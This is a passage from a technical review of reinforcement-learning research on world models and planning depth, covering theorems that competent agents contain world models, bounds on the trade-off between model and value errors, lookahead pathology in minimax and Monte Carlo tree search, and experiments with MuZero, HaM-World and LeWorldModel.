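Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

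*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as making an outcome happen, or avoiding it, several times in a row. The error then shrinks roughly as log *n*/*n*.

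### Certifying one transition at a time

The original theorem needs one value of δ that holds for every goal it uses, so it works poorly for models that are accurate in some areas and not in others. Suppose the robot knows one room perfectly and has never entered another. If it always fails at some goal in the second room, δ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite, even for the room it knows. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and its goal, which is a common kind, will break any such uniform guarantee if goals can be deep enough. This is because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that is 2 per cent less likely than the best agent to achieve each of 35 independent subgoals has less than half the best agent's chance of achieving them all.

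Lu and colleagues instead test each transition separately, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition's probability, *P*. The agent chooses between making the transition occur exactly *r* times in *n* attempts and exactly *r* + 1 times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when *P* is greater than (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). As *r* increases, these thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal slices, and the point where the agent switches from the second goal to the first shows which slice contains *P*. With ten attempts and *P* = 0.7, the slice runs from 7/11 to 8/11, and its midpoint is 0.68.

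For a perfect agent, the error is therefore at most half a slice, which shrinks as 1/*n*. For small δ, failures add about δ*P*(1 − *P*), which does not shrink with depth. At depth 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. But for *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the earlier bound becomes tighter than theirs at a depth of roughly 600.

This precision requires the tester to already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, because the test certifies the transition only if that probability falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. The method is therefore more useful for auditing an agent in a simulator than for learning about an unknown world.

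In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, the error on certified transitions fell as goals became deeper, while the error on the rest stayed high. They then built a maze with 625 states and placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. These agents planned with an explicit model estimated from experience, so the experiments show that the test can find the accurate parts of a model known to exist, but not that a network without a planning program contains one.

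### Accurate models with short lookahead

Both theorems show that a competent agent has an accurate world model. They don't support inferring from an agent's short lookahead that its model is inaccurate, which the model-error explanation would require.

An experimenter may be able to extract a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use that model to run simulations. The agent could in principle store its choices in an enormous table, and the extraction procedure would still recover the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Cifuentes's proof makes it especially clear that the agent need not simulate. After the first action, the best strategy for his test goals is to wander at random, so the agent only has to work out which alternative is more likely.

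For example, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network chooses its turns by combining the legal moves at its current intersection with a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed the compass, the network's turns stayed legal but it became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Neither mechanism requires simulating a route. They did not test whether the network also looks ahead, but training on random walks does little to encourage lookahead. If its lookahead is short, the training signal is a more likely cause than the map.

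Poor performance on distant goals is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have a bad model or may plan badly with a good one. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about uncertified transitions. The theorem about immediate goals doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it concerns an agent's goals and not how the agent computes its actions. For example, a chess network trained to win has a distant goal even if it picks each move by pattern recognition.

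Chess and Sokoban also fall outside the theorems' assumptions. A captured piece does not return and a box in a corner stays there, so some states can't be reached from others. Even if the theorems applied, the 1/√*n* rate would not help, because every transition probability in a deterministic game is 0 or 1. That makes *P*(1 − *P*) zero, so the first bound requires a perfect model at any depth above 1. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how well Leela's network, or the Sokoban agent, which appears to have a partial model of the game's transitions, predicts the states a long rollout would visit.

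## The depth at which more lookahead stops helping

Simulating one more step before applying the value function reduces the effect of a wrong score through discounting, but it also adds a model prediction that could be wrong. In Sokoban, the value function's score may not reflect that a box two pushes from its target is about to get stuck. Simulating the two pushes reveals the problem if the model predicts them correctly, but not if the model wrongly removes an obstacle.

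### A bound on the loss

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a bound that includes both the model's errors and the value function's. Their method, LOOP, simulates *H* steps with a learned model, adds a value estimate for the last state, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Compared with the best possible policy, such an agent loses at most

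2/(1 − γᴴ) × [*C* + *e*ₚ/2 + γᴴ*e*ᵥ]

in total discounted reward, where

*C* = *R*ₘₐₓ*e*ₘ(γ + 2γ² + … + (*H* − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴ*He*ₘ*V*ₘₐₓ.

Here γ is the discount factor and *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest one-step reward. The model error *e*ₘ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next states, over all states and actions. The value error *e*ᵥ is the value function's largest possible error at any state, and *V*ₘₐₓ is the highest value the function can give. Rewards and values are never negative. The optimisation error *e*ₚ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best plan in the model.

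*C* follows from the linear growth law for partly random environments. Under that law, model error can distort the reward after *t* steps by *te*ₘ*R*ₘₐₓ and the final value by *He*ₘ*V*ₘₐₓ. The factor 1/(1 − γᴴ) equals 1 + γᴴ + γ²ᴴ + …, as if the loss recurred every *H* steps. The factor of 2 is usual for a planner that picks the plan that scores best in its model.

Suppose that γ = 0.99, *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, *V*ₘₐₓ = 10, *e*ᵥ = 1 and *e*ₚ = 0. The bound then takes these values:

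| Steps simulated (*H*) | Exact model | *e*ₘ = 0.001 | *e*ₘ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 200 | 218 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 41.1 | 62.2 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 15.5 | **44.4** |
| 30 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 50.2 |
| 51 | 3.0 | **9.1** | 63.9 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 142.6 |

With an exact model, every extra step lowers the bound. With a model error of 1 per cent, the bound is lowest at 15 steps, and with an error of 0.1 per cent it is lowest at 51. As long as the best depth is well below the effective horizon of 100 steps, it is roughly proportional to the square root of *e*ᵥ/*e*ₘ. Cutting the model error to a quarter therefore roughly doubles the best depth, as does quadrupling the value function's error.

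These bounds are more useful for seeing the shape of the trade-off than for predicting real losses. No policy can earn more than 11 here, because the value function never exceeds 10 and is wrong by at most 1. Every bound for a 1 per cent error is above 11, so none of them provides a useful guarantee. The bounds for a 0.1 per cent error are below 11 only between 26 and 110 steps.

### Why model error alone doesn't set a best depth

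The best depths in the table depend heavily on one assumption. If *e*ₚ is zero, the bound can be rearranged as

2γ*R*ₘₐₓ*e*ₘ/(1 − γ)² + 2γᴴ/(1 − γᴴ) × [*e*ᵥ − *He*ₘ(*R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) − *V*ₘₐₓ)].

The example caps the value function at 10. If the cap is instead 100, which is *R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), the total an agent would collect if it earned the largest reward at every step, the inner bracket is zero and the model's contribution is 2γ*R*ₘₐₓ*e*ₘ/(1 − γ)² at every depth. Only the value error's contribution still changes with *H*, and it keeps shrinking, so the bound never rises. With a model error of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 218 at one step, 32 at 15 and 21 at 100.

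This happens because ending a rollout early doesn't undo the errors already in it. The value function scores the predicted state, and if that state is wrong, the score may be wrong by as much as all the later rewards together. Stopping early limits this error only if values vary less than the rewards seem to allow. In chess they do, because a game gives only one reward, but the bound then overstates how much error depth adds, since *C* allows for a full reward at every simulated step.

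Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar bound whose model term does grow with depth, even when values span the full range. It grows because their bound counts *H* steps' worth of accumulated error at every simulated step after the first, while the bound from Sikchi and colleagues counts only *t* steps' worth at step *t*. A looser bound can therefore make deeper lookahead appear harmful only because it overestimates the effect of model error.

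In the bound by Efroni and colleagues, too, the loss from model error doesn't depend on lookahead depth. Model error alone therefore doesn't explain why an agent should look only a few steps ahead, so some other condition must also hold. The model might be less accurate in the states that long rollouts reach, which a single worst-case *e*ₘ cannot express. Small differences between states might grow quickly, as they do when the stretch factor *L* is above 1. The optimisation error might rise with depth because there are more plans to search. Or the value function might be so good that lookahead has little left to correct. If *e*ᵥ is zero and the value cap is below *R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), the bound is lowest at a single step.

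### Short horizons as protection against overfitting

Another reason to plan less far ahead is that a planner can overfit when it estimates a model from limited experience and then treats that model as true, much as a curve with too many parameters fits the noise in its data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015).

Suppose an agent has tried each action five times. An action that works half the time has a 19 per cent chance of working at least four times out of five, so in a large environment some actions will look much better than they are. A planner searches for the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick them. If it combines three actions that each work half the time but worked four times out of five when tried, it estimates that the sequence will succeed 51 per cent of the time, when the true figure is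 12.5 per cent. A longer horizon lets the planner combine more of these lucky estimates.

Jiang and colleagues made this precise by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. If the planner considers only the immediate reward and no two actions tie, there is one such policy. As the planning discount factor rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. Unless every state has the same best immediate reward, the set eventually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024.

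The proof that no policy leaves the set works by slowing the world down. A policy that is optimal at a discount factor of 0.5 is optimal at 0.9 in a slower version of the same world, where the state stays the same eight times out of nine. Rewards that were one step away are typically nine steps away in the slower version.

Their bound on the loss is easiest to read in terms of effective horizons. Let *h* be the horizon the agent plans with and *h*₀ the horizon over which its performance counts. If the agent has observed each action *n* times in each state and the largest reward is 1, its loss is at most

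(*h*₀ − *h*) + 2*h*²√(ln(2*SAN*/*p*)/(2*n*)),

with probability at least 1 − *p*, where *N* is the number of policies that could be optimal. The part in the first bracket is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it falls as *h* rises. The rest is the cost of overfitting, which grows with *h* but shrinks with more data. For a fixed *N*, the best *h* is proportional to √*n*, so planning twice as far takes four times the data.

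The bound requires far more data than planners need in practice. For 10 states, 2 actions, all 1,024 policies and 95 per cent confidence, the best horizon under the bound reaches 10 steps only when the agent has about 10,900 samples of every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect in 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size, where the agent learned from 5 to 50 random sequences of ten steps. The loss fell and then rose again as the planning horizon grew. On average, the best planning discount factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, even though performance was measured over an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost all of the individual environments.

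They also tested a way to choose the horizon without knowing the true environment. The agent plans with a model estimated from two-thirds of its data, scores the plan in a model estimated from the remaining third, and repeats this for each third. Choosing the horizon with the best average score gave a loss close to that of the best fixed horizon at every data size.

Sikchi and colleagues expect lookahead to help most when data is scarce, because a learned value function is then likely to be worse than the learned model. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Jiang and colleagues if the benefit of lookahead depends on the relative size of the errors. Jiang and colleagues studied a planner with no separately learned value function, so their result shows when to discount distant rewards more heavily, not when to replace a simulated step with a learned estimate.

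Overfitting to chance outcomes is also less of a concern in chess and Sokoban because their rules are deterministic. An agent that records every transition separately needs to see each one only once to model it exactly, though its model has no information about transitions it hasn't seen. A neural network can still generalise wrongly from its experience, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of error.

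Even with an exact model, looking further ahead eventually stops changing the decision. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, there is a discount factor above which the same policy is always optimal. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) calls this the Blackwell discount factor and measures the loss from planning with a lower one. It builds on *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, in which Jiang, Singh and Tewari showed that the loss depends on the structure of the problem. For example, if actions don't affect which state comes next, planning only one step ahead loses nothing. A recommender system whose suggestions don't influence later ones is close to this case. In deterministic games, different actions usually lead to different states, so the measure of how much actions affect the next state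 is often at its maximum and gives little reason to plan less far ahead. Lefebvre and Durand also extend the analysis to agents that cannot see the whole state, and find support for shorter horizons in that setting.

### When deeper search hurts although the rules are exact

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave an accurate simulator to UCT, the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search, and tested it on RockSample, a standard benchmark, using a 7 × 8 map. Planning to an intermediate depth earned the most reward whether UCT simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of sequences. Although the simulator was accurate at each step, the planner had too few samples to estimate values deep in the tree.

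Game theorists have known since around 1980 that in some artificial games, deeper minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the move best for itself, leads to worse decisions. This is called lookahead pathology. It can occur even when the program knows the rules perfectly and searches every line to the chosen depth, because it still has to estimate the value of the positions where it stops.

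Suppose a game has 30 possible moves at every turn, and a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win. A program in a winning position labels each position it evaluates "won" or "lost", and each label independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the program evaluates the 30 positions after its own move and picks at random among those labelled "won" (or among all of them if there are none), it picks the winning move 74 per cent of the time. If it searches one ply deeper, to the positions after its opponent's reply, it does so only 48 per cent of the time.

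After the right move, all 30 replies leave the program winning. The program assumes that its opponent will pick the reply that looks worst for the program, so one wrong label among the 30 makes the right move look like a loss, which happens 45 per cent of the time. With only two moves per turn, the same extra ply reduces accuracy only from 98 to 97 per cent.

In *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) studied three influences together and found that pathology increases with the branching factor (the number of moves available per turn) and decreases as neighbouring positions become more similar and evaluations more fine-grained. Similarity helps because bad moves then tend to have many refutations, and the program has to misjudge all of them before a bad move looks good. In chess, a player who loses a queen for nothing is usually worse off whatever happens next.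 A fine-grained evaluation helps because it can rank moves that "won" or "lost" would leave tied.

Real games have a good deal of this similarity, which is one reason deeper search has generally made chess programs stronger. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, where a single player slides numbered tiles into order. They concluded that the problem was more common than researchers had thought.

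The 8-puzzle is relevant here because, like Sokoban, it has no opponent. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) gives an example in which the error rises from 0.461 at a depth of one step to 0.486 at two. The evaluation used there never overestimates the distance to the goal and is consistent from one state to the next, two properties that are normally desirable in search. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), pathology is a practical problem for programs that find routes on maps, whereas in two-player games it had mostly appeared in theoretical analyses.

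### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether UCT has the same weakness. UCT mostly searches moves that look promising but also tries neglected ones, and an exploration constant sets the balance. It scores a move by averaging all the evaluations below it, so one wrong label distorts the score less than in minimax.

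Averaging creates a different problem. In a game with 10 moves per turn where, as before, exactly one move keeps a win, all of the opponent's replies to the right move leave the player winning. So do 90 per cent of the replies to a wrong move, because the opponent also has only one move that wins. One ply further on, 10 per cent of positions are winning for the player after the right move and 9 per cent after a wrong one, and at the next ply the figures are 91 and 90.9 per cent. The gap shrinks tenfold with each ply, so if UCT explores every branch evenly, a bigger tree makes good and bad moves look more alike.

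Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can make UCT choose worse moves as it searches more, even if it evaluates every position correctly. Their theorem requires a large exploration constant, about 330 for a tree of 100 positions, but in experiments they often saw the same effect at much lower values.

The experiments used artificial games 50 plies deep and trees of 10 to 100,000 positions. The evaluations imitated the range of scores that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, gives to won and lost positions. The critical rate, which is the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one, mattered most. At a critical rate of 1, UCT got worse with more search at every branching factor and exploration constant tested. At 0.9, it did so mainly when there were many moves per turn and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it hardly ever did. Minimax began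 to get worse with deeper search at a critical rate of about 0.7. Fine-grained evaluations didn't prevent this, contrary to what earlier work suggested.

Dangerous positions, those with a high critical rate, are common in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply Stockfish searches as a substitute for the true result and estimated that about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. These estimates don't show that UCT plays chess worse when it searches more, because the critical rate is constant in their artificial games but changes from position to position in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan left tests on real games to future work. They also varied the size of the tree, not its depth directly.

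If an agent makes worse decisions when it looks further ahead, its world model may be wrong, but its value function may also be inaccurate for the final states, or its search may be averaging away the difference between good and bad moves. To separate model error from the other causes, an experimenter can replace the learned model with the exact rules and change nothing else. If extra depth still makes the agent's decisions worse, the model is not the only cause.

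### Choosing a depth for each state

Since neither models nor evaluations are equally reliable everywhere, a planner can do better by varying its search depth from state to state. For two-player games with known rules, *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* argues that any game either player can win should contain some locally pathological regions. It modifies minimax to track the likely error in each position's score and to stop searching where more depth would increase that error. On kalah, the modified search outperformed ordinary minimax when the degree of pathology was high.

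A planner that uses a learned model needs an estimate of how wrong the model will be. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed AdaMVE, which learns this estimate from experience. It extends model-based value expansion, which uses short rollouts during training to give the value function better targets rather than to choose the agent's actions directly.

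AdaMVE learns to forecast model error in the way that a value function forecasts reward. After each real step, it measures the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, and it learns to forecast the total of these errors over the next *h* steps. The forecast for *h* steps is the error at the current step plus the discounted forecast for *h* − 1 steps from the next state. An agent in a Sokoban-like game could learn that its model is accurate in the open room where it stands but will fail in about four steps, when it reaches the crowded corner.

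Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in the rollout's value estimate is at most this total multiplied by a constant. Because the constant is usually unknown, AdaMVE averages the estimates from every horizon between zero and a maximum rather than stopping when the error passes a threshold. It gives each estimate a weight proportional to exp(−*E*/τ), where *E* is the forecast error for that horizon and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the error grows.

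If the maximum is 10 steps and the model is perfect, all eleven horizons from zero to 10 get equal weight, and the average horizon is 5. If the model is perfect for four steps and badly wrong after that, horizons zero to four share nearly all the weight, and the average is about 2. If the model is badly wrong from the first step, the average is close to zero and the agent relies on its value function alone.

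In one demonstration, an agent had to learn to navigate a four-room maze, and its model was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Ordinary value expansion, which uses the same horizon everywhere, failed to converge. AdaMVE used longer horizons where the model was good, and it learned better than both ordinary value expansion and a method with no model.

AdaMVE doesn't estimate the value function's error, although the LOOP bound suggests that this matters just as much as the model's error. A slightly inaccurate model may still be worth using in a state where the value function is badly wrong, but AdaMVE would shorten the horizon there. An earlier method, STEVE, comes closer to comparing the two errors. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, STEVE trains several models and favours the horizons whose estimates vary least. But models trained on the same data can make the same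 mistake, so estimates that vary little can still be wrong.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also mix horizons, but their weights change during training rather than from state to state. They argue that the best horizon can't be set directly in practice because the errors in the model and the value function are usually unknown. Their planner gives the estimate from *i* simulated steps a weight of (1 − λ)λⁱ, and the longest rollout gets the remaining weight. With λ = 0.8 and a maximum of 10 steps, the average horizon is about 3.6. They lower λ as the agent gains experience, so the planner relies on the model early on and shifts toward the value function as that improves. They tested this on simulated robots with deliberately faulty models, such as a model of a cart balancing a pole that underestimated their masses, and reported performance comparable to planning with the true dynamics.

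## Experiments with planners that search in a learned model

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, plays board games and Atari games by running Monte Carlo tree search in a model that it learns from its own play. The search and the model are separate parts, so researchers can lengthen the search without changing the model, or swap the model for an exact simulator without changing the search. The two are harder to separate in a network that looks ahead internally.

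### Searching beyond the training depth

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, whose model consists of three functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, an array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and gives a probability for each action, serving as both value function and policy network. In training, the model predicts five steps in a row from a real position, and the program corrects the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities at every step. Training doesn't require the hidden states to resemble real positions, so researchers must judge the model by the rewards and values it predicts.

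The search can go deeper than five steps. Each simulation follows the existing tree to its edge and adds one new position, so a given number of simulations reaches deeper when the search considers fewer moves in each position. If it considered only three, the first five plies would contain 363 positions, and the 800 simulations that MuZero runs per move in board games would be enough to go past them. If it instead spread its simulations evenly over all the legal moves in Go, even 80,000 would not cover every position two plies ahead.

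Schrittwieser and colleagues tested longer searches in Go by giving the trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. They compared it with AlphaZero, an earlier program that runs a similar search with the exact rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero even in the longest searches. If errors in its model had been building up along deeper lines of play, it should have fallen behind. The two programs were trained separately, so a better value function in MuZero could have hidden some of the effect of model errors. Still, the result shows that a learned model of a deterministic board game can support far more search than its training used.

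In Atari, by contrast, the average score across 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and eventually dropped a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume this is because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. But the policy network also played well without search, which suggests to them that it had already learned much of what search could add. In that case, longer searches would help little even with a perfect model.

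In the Ms. Pacman experiment, search improved on the policy network's own choices at every stage of training, so the network had not learned everything that search could add. Longer searches helped much less than in Go, however. This difference is consistent with model error, but it could also arise because precise calculation many moves ahead matters more in Go.

### Replacing the learned model with the real game

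In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) separated some of these causes. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for sequences of actions with the reward those actions earned in the real game.

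When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short sequences. It grew steadily up to the number of steps used in training, which was ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout, and was much larger over 50 steps. Training a model to predict rewards and values directly, without reconstructing the screen, did not stop errors from compounding.

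The error also depended on which actions the model was given. He et al. tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three games and throughout training. For a similar reason, models from early in training gave poor evaluations of the policies that the same agents followed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching deeper in a model won't find a better policy if the model's predictions don't rank that policy higher.

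To see how much this limits planning, He and colleagues ran the same tree search in the learned model and in the real game. They also ran it with and without the policy prior, the policy network's probabilities, which steer the search towards promising actions. Without the prior, the search treated all actions as equally promising. In every version, they replaced the value function with random rollouts from the edge of the tree, so any benefit of search had to come from the model.

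Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search in the real game. With the prior and enough simulations, search in the learned model improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the real game. In Breakout, extra simulations helped, but the search never did better than the policy network alone.

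Despite the Breakout result, search did help the complete program. When MuZero searched with its value function, it played Breakout substantially better than its policy network alone. Much of that gain probably came from the value function, since the gain disappeared when random rollouts replaced it.

Random rollouts are also an especially hard test for the learned model, because they include many actions that the agent would hardly ever choose, and the model's predictions are worst for those actions. Ordinary MuZero does not use random rollouts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model can't support planning from scratch than that it harms MuZero's usual search.

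### How the policy prior protects the search

In the real game, search without the prior quickly caught up with search that used it as the number of simulations rose, because enough search can make up for a lack of guidance. In the learned model, the gap between the two did not close quickly. He and colleagues infer that the prior not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts well.

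The rule for choosing which action to simulate shows how this happens. At each position, MuZero picks the action with the highest

*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*).

*Q* is the action's average score so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *P* is its probability under the prior. *N* is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, *n* is the number of those that took this action, and *c* starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly. An untried action has a *Q* of zero, so only the second term can lead the search to try it.

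Suppose the prior gives two actions probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent. If the first action's value keeps averaging 0.6, the search runs more than 2,000 simulations before it tries the second. MuZero normally runs 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari, so it would never try the second action. With equal probabilities, it would try the second action by the fourth simulation.

The policy network learns to imitate the agent's past choices, and the model learns from games in which the agent made those choices. Actions to which the policy network assigns a high prior probability are therefore also the most common in the model's training data. He et al. checked this link in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. When the prior guided the search, the simulated action sequences were closer to those the policy network rated as likely, and the model's errors on them were smaller, than when the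 search treated all actions equally.

MuZero also relies on the prior to avoid illegal moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the search check the legality of moves only in the current position. Beyond that position, the search can simulate illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the model has learned to keep predicting the same result.

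The policy network's prior keeps MuZero's search away from the inaccurate parts of the learned model, but it also makes good actions hard to find when the network wrongly assigns them a low probability. Even if the search tries such an action, the model may evaluate it incorrectly.

The Sokoban agent in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* could cope with a bad model in another way, by learning to ignore the later part of a rollout. MuZero's search has no mechanism for this. It averages the score at the end of each simulation into *Q* for every action along the path, regardless of the simulation's depth.

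### When a little search is enough

Much of the benefit of search in MuZero comes during training. According to He and colleagues, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, found that planning mainly helps the policy network learn, by producing more informative games and better targets to imitate. After training, planning did not significantly improve on the policy network in most of the domains tested, even with large search budgets. He and colleagues suggest that the policy may already have been optimal.

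Even the searches used in training can be small. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once, and it still learned an effective policy. With more simulations, it learned faster and played much better. A similar network trained without search, using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions directly from experience, learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

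A later version of MuZero's search, by Danihelka and colleagues, plays Go strongly with only two or four simulations per move, according to He and colleagues. Two simulations add two positions to the tree, so the search can't look more than two plies ahead. Beyond that, the program must rely mostly on its value function and policy network. A very short search can therefore be enough for strong play in Go, even though MuZero's model supports very long searches in the same game.

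### Longer horizons in robot control

HaM-World, a recent planner for simulated robots, allows a more direct test of depth because the number of steps it looks ahead is set by hand. Before every action, it samples 128 sequences of six actions, simulates each one in its learned model, and shifts its sampling towards the best 16. It repeats this process six times. Each action lasts two or four simulator steps, depending on the task, so a six-action plan covers 12 or 24 simulator steps.

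*HaM-World* reports that increasing the horizon beyond 6 to 14 steps lowered the return on three of four tasks and made planning take 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. This pattern is consistent with the bound from Sikchi and colleagues, which can predict a best horizon when both the model and the value function are imperfect.

Factors other than model error could also be responsible. HaM-World trains on sequences of eight steps, so longer plans run the model for more steps than it was trained on. A longer plan also has more actions to choose, so 128 samples cover the possible plans less thoroughly unless the designers raise that number too. Planning with the exact simulator, as He and colleagues did for MuZero, would help separate these causes.

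Measurements of the model's error do show a deterioration over the same range. *HaM-World* compares its own model with versions of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 built for the experiment. These are the errors after three, five and seven simulated steps, averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaM-World | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 |

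HaM-World starts with the lowest error, but its error nearly triples between three and seven steps, while TD-MPC2's barely changes. HaM-World has the lowest error on all four tasks at three and five steps, on two at ten, on one at fifteen and on none at twenty, so its advantage is limited to roughly the range in which it plans.

Each figure is a sum of squared errors over a model's own hidden state, which has 48 numbers in HaM-World and 128 in TD-MPC2, so the rows are not on a common scale and comparisons between them need some caution. The change along each row is easier to interpret, though a flat row may reflect forgetting rather than a good model, as *SmallWorlds* suggested.

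The model with the lowest error doesn't always produce the best agent. On Cheetah Run, where a simulated animal has to run as fast as possible, DreamerV3 earned the highest return of the five methods tested, 216 to HaM-World's 184, even though DreamerV3's error after seven steps was 24.6 and HaM-World's was 2.7. DreamerV3 doesn't plan before it acts, so a bad rollout can't directly determine its next action. On Cartpole Swingup, SAC, which has no world model, earned the highest return.

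Model accuracy and performance correspond much more closely when the planner stays the same. *HaM-World* tested seven versions of its own system, including one without memory and one without a built-in tendency to conserve energy. The versions rank in the same order by error after six steps on Reacher Easy, where a robot arm reaches for a target, as they do by return on Cheetah Run. The version without memory came last on both, with nearly four times the error of the full system and about a third of its return. The ablation reports error and return on different tasks, and all seven versions share a default horizon of six steps. This is evidence that a better model helps at a fixed depth, but it does not show that one would make a longer horizon worthwhile.

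These figures come from only three training runs per method, each with 100,000 steps of experience. *HaM-World* argues that its model's short accurate range is enough because the agent observes the true state again after every action. That is a reasonable defence of short plans on these tasks, where rewards arrive often and a value function estimates the rewards beyond the end of the plan. It would be weaker in Sokoban, where replanning can't undo a push.

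### When better predictions lead to worse plans

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* independently reproduces LeWorldModel, a model that predicts hidden states from images, on a task called TwoRoom. It is the study in which a lower one-step error did not mean better planning. In TwoRoom, a point has to move to a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Each prediction covers five frames, and the planner looks five predictions ahead, so a plan covers 25 frames. The planner carries out the whole plan before making another.

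The reproduction compared the original LeWorldModel release, an early reimplementation, and a later reimplementation that fixed errors in data preparation. One-step error is scaled so that a model that always predicts no movement scores 1. Near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded episode, and far goals were 100 frames ahead. The agent had 50 steps to reach a near goal and either 50 or 150 to reach a far one.

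| Version | One-step error | Near goals | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reimplementation | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reimplementation | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Lower error went with more success on near goals, but on far goals the least accurate model, the early reimplementation, was by far the best. The paper states that choosing by one-step error would have picked the corrected version, which it calls the worst of the three. Its own figures show slightly less success for the released version, though the difference between those two could easily be chance. The early reimplementation's advantage is less likely to be chance, because with 50 steps it reached 18 far goals that the corrected version missed and missed only one that the corrected version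 reached.

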